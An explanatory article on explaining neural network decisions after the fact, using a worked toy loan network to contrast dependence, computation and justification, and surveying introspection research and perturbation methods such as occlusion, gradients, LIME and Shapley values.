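# Explaining neural network decisions after the fact: input perturbation, its limits and machine-generated reasons

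## Neural networks, their decisions and three meanings of "why"

Explainable artificial intelligence is the field that tries to explain why a machine-learning system gave a particular output. Its hardest cases are artificial neural networks, the systems behind most current image recognition, machine translation and chatbots. A network produces an answer (a diagnosis, a credit decision, a paragraph of text) without explaining how it reached it, so researchers have to infer the reasons afterwards. Some change the input and observe how the output changes. Others try to make the machine state its reasons in words. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a broader programme to develop systems that users could understand and that still performed nearly as well. How well these approaches work depends on what a person means by "why", which can mean at least three different things. Telling these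 meanings apart requires some knowledge of how a network reaches a decision.

### How a network computes and learns

A neural network is a mathematical function: numbers go in and numbers come out. It consists of many small units that all work in the same way. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, adds one more constant (the bias) and passes the total through a simple non-linear function. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in the textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, work through one unit by hand. Its inputs are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, its weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and its bias 0.5:

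0.5 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.87

The non-linear function in this example is the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^−z), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. It turns 0.87 into 0.70, which is the unit's activation. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of these numbers at one layer. A simpler and very common alternative to the sigmoid is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero.

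Units are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its input. The layers between input and output, called hidden layers, greatly extend what a network can compute. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that a single unit with a simple cut-off cannot compute "exactly one of these two inputs is on". Jurafsky and Martin show a small network that can. One hidden ReLU unit computes x1 + x2, another computes x1 + x2 − 1, and the output is the first minus twice the second. For the inputs 1 and 0, the hidden values are 1 and 0, and the output is 1. For 1 and 1, they are 2 and 1, and the output is 0. Switching on the second input raises the output when the first is off and lowers it when the first is on, so the second input's contribution depends on the value of the first.

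An algorithm sets the network's weights, most commonly through supervised learning (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015). Developers collect examples with known answers, such as labelled photographs or old loans with a record of who repaid. They run an example through the network and compute the error, a number that measures how far the output is from the right answer. The algorithm then calculates how much the error would rise or fall if each weight grew by a tiny amount, and moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this on small batches of examples until the average error stops falling. Finally, the developers try the network on a test set of examples that were not used in training.

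The last layer of a neural network outputs a set of scores. Given a photograph of a Samoyed, a white dog that looks rather like a wolf, one network that LeCun and colleagues describe produced a score of 16 for "Samoyed", 5.7 for "Papillon" and 0.4 for "white wolf". A function called softmax can convert scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all, so that the probabilities add up to one. People choose the rule that turns scores or probabilities into a decision, such as taking the category with the highest score or acting whenever a probability passes some threshold. A lender can therefore change who gets a loan by moving the threshold, without changing any of the network's weights.

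Language models are neural networks too. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, though strictly it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one and appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of writing, then to follow instructions, then to match human preferences, and then to solve problems whose answers a computer can check. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights and biases. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Researchers used to elicit it with worked examples in the prompt, but current models write it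 by default because of their training. The network generates it token by token, like any other text, and uses it as input for the tokens that follow. It also looks like a record of how the model reached its answer.

### Explaining after training

A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's decision produced after training, without changing how the model decides. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a book on interpretable machine learning, Molnar contrasts this with interpretability by design, where developers use only models that people can read, such as a short decision tree. He concedes that the border is blurry, since even the coefficients of logistic regression, a standard "readable" model, need some reworking before they mean much. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that still has to be checked.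 They point to attention, which gives some words of a text more weight than others. Several researchers had taken attention weights for a built-in explanation before later work cast doubt on them.

Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation concerns one output, such as the refusal of one person's application. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over many cases. One global method is to take a single feature (a part of the input that someone can vary or score, such as income), shuffle its values among all the applicants and measure how much the model's error grows. This may show that income matters a lot on average, but it doesn't show whether income affected a particular refusal.

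### One refused loan

Suppose a lender uses a network to estimate the chance that an applicant will fail to repay, and refuses whenever the estimate is above 0.5. The network here is invented, and absurdly small, so that the whole computation fits on the page. It takes three features. The first, x1, is 1 if the applicant has spent less than a year in the current job and 0 otherwise. The second, x2, is 1 if the applicant lives in one particular postcode district and 0 otherwise. The third, x3, is the applicant's debt as a fraction of yearly income. There are two hidden units and one output:

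h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x3 − 0.5)

estimate = sigmoid(−2 + 3 × h1 + 4 × h2)

An applicant has been in the job for eight months, lives in the district and owes 0.4 of a year's income. Then h1 is 1, h2 is 0, the total is 1 and the estimate is 0.73, so the lender refuses.

An applicant who asks why may want to know which features the refusal depended on. Changing them one at a time gives the answer. With more than a year in the job, h1 falls to 0, the total to −2 and the estimate to 0.12, and the lender approves the loan. An address outside the district has the same effect. Paying off the debt changes nothing, because h2 is already 0. So the refusal depended on time in the job and postcode, but not on debt. This answer is local, meaning that it applies to this applicant. Debt does affect the model's decisions about others, since owing more than a full year's income is enough on its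 own for a refusal.

Someone who asks "why" may instead want to know the computation that produced the refusal. In this network, one hidden unit, h1, responds only when a short time in the job and the postcode occur together. Another developer could replace h1 with two units, ReLU(x1) and ReLU(x1 − x2), with output weights of 3 and −3. The first unit raises the total for everyone with a short time in the job, and the second cancels that increase for people who live outside the district. Both networks give every possible applicant the same estimate, and the same features matter in each, but they compute the estimate differently. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, draw much the same distinction between explaining a model's behaviour and interpreting its internal representations and algorithms. They also note that although the weights of real networks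 are known, what they encode is still not readable.

Finally, "why" can ask what grounds, if any, would justify the refusal. Inspecting the network cannot settle this alone, because the answer also depends on facts about lending and on the rules lenders ought to follow. Suppose this lender's policy forbids counting an address against anyone and requires it to disregard a short time in a job if the previous employer closed down, as this applicant's did. Then the two features that produced the refusal do nothing to justify it. Conversely, a recent bankruptcy that the applicant had hidden might be a good ground for refusal, even though the network never received that information.

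AI researchers commonly use "justification" in this way. In Miller (2017), *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a justification explains why a decision is good and need not describe how the system made it. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) quotes a survey that says nearly the same and connects justification with the philosophical idea of a response that gets things right. Lawyers can use the word more strictly. According to *The Case Against Explainability* (2023), an explanation in law identifies the main factors behind a decision, and a justification includes that explanation and adds why the decision is right and just. On that view, good grounds that played no role in the decision would not be enough to justify it. The looser definition is more useful for studying machines because researchers can then ask separately whether a stated ground is good and whether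 the model used it.

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant, "We refused the loan because your short time in the job and your postcode each counted against you." This is correct about dependence, since changing either one would have reversed the outcome. It is wrong about the computation, because it suggests two separate penalties, when in this network neither feature adds anything without the other. It is also wrong as a justification, because the lender's policy rules out both grounds in this case. The lender does not say which of the three questions it is answering, and an applicant could easily take the letter as an answer to all of them.

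*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reserves the term "justification" for the decision to use a model at all, for everyone it might affect, and separates this from one person's attempt to contest or reverse an outcome. A model may do very well in training and then fail in practice because conditions have changed or because it relied on a misleading correlation. Ordinary applicants lack the statistical training to check for that, and the paper holds developers and the authorities that use the model responsible for showing that it is reliable. A refused applicant can still reasonably ask for the grounds in their own case, which even a good defence of the whole model may not supply.

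### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two qualities of an explanation. It is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output.

A letter that reads "We refused the loan because your debts are too high for your income" would seem plausible to most loan officers, since lenders do refuse people for this reason and the applicant does owe a substantial sum. But the explanation is entirely unfaithful, because debt contributed exactly zero to the total. An applicant who believed it might spend three months clearing the debt, apply again and get the same 0.73.

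An explanation can describe a network's computation accurately and still be useless to somebody who wants to know what to do next. Here is an example: "Hidden unit 1 had activation 1 and hidden unit 2 had activation 0; with output weights 3 and 4 and a bias of −2 the total was 1, whose sigmoid exceeds 0.5." An explanation like this would be much harder to use for a real network, where a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, according to Molnar. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Plausible to Actionable* that the most faithful explanations are often the least accessible to non-experts, and that plausibility depends on the reader. For example, medical jargon may impress a patient, while a doctor sees at once that the reasoning is flawed.

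Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Asking people to rate explanations can't show whether they are faithful, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need an explanation. Showing that users do better work with explanations doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and perform better, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

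Faithfulness is harder to test directly than to define. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rely on three assumptions: that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, that a model makes similar predictions on similar inputs only if it reasons about them similarly, and that the parts of an input contribute independently. The loan example breaks two of these. Its two versions make all the same predictions but compute them differently, and the job and the postcode do not contribute independently. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse all three assumptions. They also think that strict faithfulness is out of reach, since any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out and will be wrong on some input. They want to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, so that researchers can judge when an explanation is faithful enough for a given model, task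 or group of similar inputs. By that standard, the letter about the job and the postcode works fairly well for an applicant deciding whether to wait four months and reapply, but badly for an engineer trying to repair the network.

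## Why a trained network cannot simply report its reasons

The lender's small network outputs an estimate of 0.73 without an explanation. The usual argument that it cannot also give its reasons has four premises. First, training leaves a network with weights but no record of the reasons for its outputs. Second, the output contains only the information developers trained it to contain. Third, the quantities inside the network have no names, and one unit may mix several concepts. Fourth, if developers add a part that puts reasons into words, they have to train that part too, usually to match what people write or like to hear. All four premises are roughly true, but each is open to an objection, and together they don't prove that a network cannot report its reasons.

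### Weights without a record of grounds

Many older AI programs could display their reasoning because people had written it. MYCIN, which a Stanford group built in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections, held several hundred if-then rules and worked backwards through them. To identify an organism, it looked up the rules that could identify one, checked their conditions and asked the doctor for any missing fact, so each question came from a particular rule. Edward Shortliffe, its main developer, added a debugging command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter from the group's later book, the group then realized that the same rule in English would partly justify the question to a doctor, and devised a way to translate it.

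A trained network has nothing like those rules. In a real version of the loan network, the weight of 3 on h1 would result from thousands of small adjustments during training. A developer could log each one, and the log would show the error falling, but it would not contain any reason why a new job in one postcode district should count against an applicant.

Software can record every activation in a network, which gives a fuller trace of its computation than MYCIN ever printed. However, this trace is not enough to explain the network's decisions.

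But traces were not enough even for expert systems. William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993) that he wrote an essay that April on why one simple rule was so hard to understand. The rule tells doctors not to give the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. MYCIN could apply and display the rule, but the rule doesn't include the reason for it: the drug binds to calcium in developing teeth and stains them permanently. A doctor who knows this also knows when to break the rule, for instance when nothing else will save the child. Clancey found in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that even the choice and order of a rule's conditions had reasons that the rules did not state. The group discovered this when it built GUIDON, a program meant to teach students from MYCIN's rules, and was surprised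 by how little the explanations helped students.

Gilbert (1989), in *Explanation and dialogue*, similarly concluded that edited traces helped people debug a system but had limited value for most users. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, thought such traces suited the engineers who maintained a system far better than the people who used it. They proposed constructing the explanation separately from the program's own reasoning, which makes it easier to follow but means it no longer records what the program did.

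A trained network does leave a record of its computation, but it cannot report the grounds for its decisions. MYCIN's traces also showed the computation and mostly left out the justification, but people could ask the doctors who had supplied the rules for it. Clancey later became more cautious about those answers too, calling them "post-hoc design rationales" that help people see why someone wrote a rule but don't prove the rule correct.

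### An output limited to what training rewards

Suppose a second applicant has spent ten years in the same job, lives outside the district and owes 1.25 times a year's income. Then h1 is 0, h2 is 0.75, the total is −2 + 4 × 0.75 = 1 and the estimate is 0.73 again. The lender has refused the two applicants for entirely different reasons, but their estimates are identical, so nobody could work back from the estimate to the reason. Training did nothing to prevent this, because it doesn't penalize a network for mixing up reasons in its output if its estimates are good.

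This premise looks weaker for language models. They produce text, which can express reasons, and they learn from an enormous amount of writing in which people explain themselves. They also pick up abilities that no developer set as a target. It would be rash to rule out that what a model writes could reflect something about its own processing.

The explanations in a language model's training text are about other people's decisions. By learning to continue this text, the model learns which reasons tend to follow which decisions, such as a remark about debt after a loan refusal. The text contains no examples that pair an answer from this particular model with a correct account of how its weights produced it. If the model does describe its own processing correctly, it must have learned to do so as a by-product of learning something else.

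### Quantities without names

Anyone can tell what h1 in the loan network responds to by reading its short formula. In a network with billions of weights, researchers have to collect inputs that strongly activate a unit (usually called a neuron), look for what those inputs have in common, and propose a label for the unit.

For years, researchers expected that they could not interpret most neurons individually. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives the standard view that most neurons in modern language models respond to many seemingly unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition. A network has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it represents them with overlapping sets of neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts if cats activate one, cars activate the other and violins activate both, provided that cats and cars rarely appear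 together. Each neuron then responds to two unrelated things, so its activation is hard to interpret without checking the other neuron.

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to establish this view. In October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread the evidence. One famous neuron in an early image network responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks that it detects a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review.

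Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs and only 2–4% remain unexplained. By contrast, in 2023 an Anthropic study of a small model gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes much of the apparent mixing to the way neurons develop during training. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He presents this as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single thing.

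In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents describe neurons in a Qwen model, then tested whether the descriptions could predict the neurons' activity. A second model, given only a description, predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the task fairly easy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted activity simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They concede that some neurons respond to a mix of things.

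Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in a Llama model makes "John" a more likely next word both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a question about the author of the Gospel of John. Judged only by what makes it fire, this neuron would seem to mix unrelated concepts.

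If these results hold up, one unit may still mix several concepts, but this matters much less than it seemed to in 2023. Linsefors (2026) expects little superposition in neurons but does expect it in the running list of numbers that a language model passes between its layers, so some of the mixing may be there instead. The results don't affect the other half of the premise, that the quantities come without names. Researchers and their software supply the labels, and the network contains no list that connects a neuron to a word for what it does.

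Naming neurons also does not explain how they combine. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep active on each token to keep its prediction error from rising by more than 2.9%. Across the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, an account of one token in the largest model would be a list of about 286,000 labelled contributions. Shone and Dunlap likewise find that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of the neurons involved represent something related to the fact.

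In the loan network, "new job and lives in the district" is a perfect label for h1. Explaining the refusal also requires h1's output weight, the bias, the lender's threshold and the fact that h2 was 0. A reader can hold four or five such quantities in mind. With hundreds of thousands, somebody has to choose which to leave out, and the labels don't determine that choice. *Media Monitor* reports that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. Cammarata accepts that the role of combinations is an open question.

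### Training the part that speaks

The lender could add a second network that writes letters. The obvious training material is its loan officers' past letters, which mostly mention debt because that was the main reason officers refused people. The new network would learn to write about debt when an applicant owes a substantial sum. It would quite possibly write such a letter to the first applicant, even though debt played no part in that refusal. The letter would still count as a success in training, because an officer might well have written it. Training on applicants' ratings would be no better, because it would favour the letters people accept most readily.

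Gunning and Aha, who set up DARPA's programme, mention a design like this in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*. A second network could be trained to generate explanations "without explicitly identifying the original network's semantic features". Such a network could write excellent explanations of what is in a picture without any access to what the first network had relied on.

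But developers can choose a better training target. The lender could change each past applicant's features one at a time and train the letter-writer to state which changes reversed the decision. Its letters would then report which features the decision depended on about as accurately as the tests behind them. They still wouldn't describe the computation, since both versions of the loan network would get the same letters.

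Developers could instead use the network's internal activity as the training target. A natural language autoencoder, a recent tool from Anthropic, describes an activation in English, and its training rewards descriptions from which a second model can rebuild the activation. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can pass this test while being wrong about what the activation does, much as "the Lone Star State" identifies Texas without explaining why Texas came up. Even so, unlike old loan letters, this target comes from inside the network. The premise describes how developers have usually trained such parts, but they could train them differently.

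### Whether people do any better

A common response is that people can't report their reasons either. The classic source is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of its studies, 52 passers-by judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and explain them from general beliefs about what influences such choices. A language model that has learned which reasons usually go with which decisions would explain its decisions in much the same way.

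In the choice blindness experiment of Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005), 120 participants saw 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and pointed to the more attractive face in each. Sometimes the experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the rejected photograph instead. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those who later said they had suspected something. Those who didn't notice explained a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any. A 2006 follow-up analysis, which Šekrst and Geld describe, found few systematic differences in language between these explanations and those for real choices.

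The evidence doesn't show that human introspection is worthless. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that effects measured across a group can't establish what any one person had access to. In the stocking experiment, about 25% of people would have chosen the pair on the right even if position had made no difference, so many of those who denied its influence may have been correct. Šekrst and Geld also cite a 2021 brain-computer interface study in which people's reports of their choices drew partly on internal evidence about the decision. False feedback had more influence when that evidence was weak.

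The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon distinguished reports of what someone has in mind during a task from explanations of why they did something, which require further inference. Someone may therefore be right that they were looking at the stockings' weave but wrong that it determined their choice. A 2011 analysis of 94 studies, also described by Šekrst and Geld, found that thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, whereas having to describe or explain one's thinking was associated with changes in performance.

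In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues argued that regulators risk holding machines to a double standard. Courts accept a judge's reasons in terms of beliefs, aims and evidence, and don't ask for an account of the judge's neurons. Zerilli and colleagues thought that explanations of algorithmic decisions should generally be at that level too, instead of describing the system's internal architecture.

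This is a fair argument against demanding a complete account of the computation, which no refused applicant could use anyway, but it is less convincing as a defence of whatever reasons a machine produces. Explaining decisions by beliefs and aims works for people partly because listeners are people too and can guess how a judge who gave those reasons would treat the next case. A network may treat the next case quite differently, for reasons no judge would share. Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations, including automated transport, call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Asking more of a network also takes little effort, because a lender can run it on a thousand altered applications in an afternoon, which it can't do with a loan officer. And since the same network decides every application, a mistake in it affects far more people than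 one officer's bad habit.

### How strong the "cannot" is

A trained network can sometimes report something about its own processing. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a July 2026 experiment in which researchers asked the company's model Claude to choose a sport silently and then name it. Before the answer appeared, they found an activity pattern for "soccer" and replaced it with an equally strong pattern for "rugby". Claude then named rugby. The answer depended on the internal state it was supposed to report, which makes it a grounded self-report, though a very simple one.

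The same research shows how limited such reports are. The reportable patterns hold a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it named the language as French, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. The report came from something inside the model, but not from what guided its writing, so it would have been wrong as an explanation of the writing.

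Training can change what a model has available to report. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes training a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model then behaved better in the same situations even without an interruption, and removing the newly implanted patterns largely reversed the improvement. This suggests that the machinery a model uses to talk about a decision can also help make it. It doesn't show that the model can report its reasons correctly, because the researchers chose the principles first and the behaviour came to fit them.

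No training can make a network give a complete report in ordinary language, because no paragraph can hold the contributions of 286,000 neurons to one token. For shorter reports, such as which features mattered or which intermediate step led to an answer, the four premises describe a default. Nothing makes a network's stated reasons match its computation unless developers intervene, and special training may improve the match. The reports themselves can't show how much it has improved in a given model, since letters from the network that learned from old loan letters would sound just as confident as letters from the one that learned from tests. To tell the two networks apart, the lender would have to change the applicant's postcode and run the network again.

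## Explaining a decision by changing the input

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a network's input, made to see how the output changes. A simple example is changing an applicant's postcode and running the network again. This requires no access to the weights, so it works on a network with three features and on one with billions of parameters. Explanation methods based on perturbation differ in what they change, by how much, and how they summarise the results, so two methods can score the same decision quite differently even if neither contains a mistake.

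Most of these methods produce an attribution, a set of scores meant to show how much each feature contributed to the output. Scoring a feature usually means comparing the input with one from which the feature is absent. In the loan network this is easy for the postcode, because 0 already means "outside the district". In a photograph, no pixel value means "absent", but the network still needs a number for every pixel. Somebody therefore has to choose a baseline, a reference input that stands for absence, such as a patch of plain grey.

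### Covering part of the input

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether an image classifier was locating the object in a photograph or relying on its surroundings. Their network had learned from 1.3 million examples to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. They moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct category at each position. This method, called occlusion, produces a map of where covering the photograph lowers this probability most.

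One of their photographs showed a Pomeranian dog with a ball. The probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the top answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest pattern in one late layer responded to lettering on the car, but covering the wheel changed the classifier's output most.

The occlusion score of a feature is the original output minus the output when that feature is set to its baseline and the others are left unchanged. For the applicant with the new job, the scores are 0.73 − 0.12 = 0.61 for time in the job, 0.61 for the postcode and 0 for debt. These add up to 1.22, which is more than the estimate of 0.73, so they are not shares of it. Occlusion can also produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with a grey square on it, and this can distort the scores.

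### Making the change very small

One can also raise a feature by a small amount h instead of removing it, and divide the change in the output by h. As h shrinks towards zero, this ratio approaches the derivative of the output with respect to that feature. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the features. Training uses the same kind of calculation to find how the error changes with each weight.

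Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to make saliency maps of photographs. Close to any particular photograph, a deep network's score for a category is approximately a weighted sum of the pixel values, and the gradient supplies the weights. The size of each weight shows how strongly the score responds to a change in that value. For each pixel, they took the largest absolute derivative across the three colour channels. The brightest pixels on the map are those where a small change would affect the score most. One backward pass produces the whole map, whereas occlusion needs a new run for every position of the square.

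They also used the maps to draw boxes around objects, although the network had been trained only on category labels, not object positions. Their entry in a 2013 localisation contest had an error rate of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with positions. The maps therefore contained information about where objects were, though much less than a purpose-built system could extract.

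A gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to an input. For the applicant who owes 0.4 of a year's income, the derivative with respect to debt is zero, because h2 stays off until debt passes 0.5. Yet tripling the debt would by itself lead to a refusal. The derivative with respect to the postcode describes the effect of a tiny change from the value 1, which no applicant can make.

Integrated gradients averages the derivative along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance between them. For the applicant who owes 1.25 times a year's income, the total before the sigmoid does not change until debt reaches 0.5, then rises by 4 for each further unit. With no debt as the baseline, the average slope is 2.4, and 2.4 × 1.25 = 3, the whole rise from −2 to 1.

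Grad-CAM, a common variant for images, uses gradients at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. Each channel in this layer is a coarse grid of activations that shows where in the image some pattern occurs. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains, the method averages the gradient over each channel to get its weight, adds up the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values. The heatmap is blurrier than a pixel map, but pixel maps tend to be noisy, and late layers carry more information about which category is present.

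### Fitting a simple model near one input

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) changes many parts of the input at once. It then finds the short weighted sum of recognisable parts that best approximates the model near that input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* as a way to explain any classifier, whatever its internal structure.

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words, or patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes thousands of variants, each with a random selection of the parts removed. In a text the words disappear, and in a photograph the patches turn grey. The model runs on every variant, and its outputs become the data for a new, much simpler model. Variants that resemble the original count for more, according to the weight

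π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the original input, z is a variant, D is a measure of the distance between them, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If f is the original model and g the simple one, LIME looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

where z′ is a list of ones and zeros recording which parts the variant kept. The sum measures how badly g imitates f, with nearby variants counting most. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. In practice Ribeiro and colleagues simply allowed at most K non-zero weights. They chose the K parts with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most weights to zero, and then fitted the weights of those parts by least squares. The user sees a short list of words or patches with their weights.

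With 5,000 variants of the input, explaining a prediction from a large collection of decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016. Explaining one from Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose important features they already knew, because they had restricted each model to at most ten features for any input. LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. A rival procedure removed words one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the prediction changed. It did much worse on decision trees, where removing one word often doesn't change the prediction.

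They also acknowledged two limits. A weighted sum of patches cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because every patch is equally sepia. And if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, there may be no weighted sum that imitates it well. They suggested showing users the size of the remaining error, which gives some warning of this.

In one example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On a new set of web pages about religion, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%. A version trained without many of the misleading words scored 88.6% on the newsgroup posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Crowd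 workers with no expertise in machine learning could usually pick the better classifier from the explanations, even though it had the lower score on the newsgroup posts.

### The husky and wolf experiment

The best-known demonstration of LIME uses a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained badly. They chose 20 training photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression on activations from an early layer of the Inception network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal looked like.

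The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine-learning course. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct, but the classifier labeled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies. They answered again after seeing the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted patches of snow for the misclassified husky.

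| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This experiment is close to the best case for explaining by perturbation. The classifier had a serious fault, which more than half the students missed when they saw that it had labeled eight of the ten photographs correctly. Nearly all of them recognized the fault after seeing the explanations. The experiment also avoids a problem with asking people to rate explanations, because the researchers knew independently what the classifier relied on and could check the students' answers against it.

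The test was still favourable, because the fault was a single, obvious thing that filled a large part of the picture, and patches were well suited to showing it. The students also knew about misleading correlations, and 12 of them had thought of snow before seeing any explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues had no comparison group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from answering the same questions twice. With only 27 people, the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the rise from 12 to 25 is large, and answering twice seems unlikely to account for all of it.

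### Sharing out the output

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a payout among players who had earned it together. *Shapley Values*, another chapter of Molnar's book, applies this to predictions. The players are the feature values of one input, and the payout to be divided among them is the model's output for that input minus its average output.

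Shapley's answer is to add the features one at a time, credit each with the change that it causes on arrival, and average over every possible order of arrival. With M features, the score of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of features in S. v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i, and the second is the change in output when i is added to S.

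For the refused applicant, the baseline can be someone who has been in the same job for years, lives outside the district and has no debt, which gives an estimate of 0.119. The inputs are then changed to the applicant's values one at a time. If time in the job changes before the postcode, the estimate stays the same until the postcode changes, then rises by 0.612. In the reverse order, the postcode has no effect and time in the job produces the whole rise. Debt has no effect in any order. Averaged over all six orders, time in the job and the postcode each get 0.306 and debt gets 0, and 0.119 + 0.306 + 0.306 gives the applicant's estimate of 0.731.

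These scores add up, unlike the occlusion scores, but they wrongly suggest two separate penalties of equal size, as the lender's letter did.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made Shapley values the standard way to score features and named the approach SHAP. They considered all methods that explain an output as a base value plus one score per feature, including LIME and several others, and required three properties. The base value and the scores must add up to the output. A feature that is missing from the input must get a score of zero. If the model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same, whatever the other features are, its score must not fall. They used earlier results from game theory to show that only Shapley values have all three properties.

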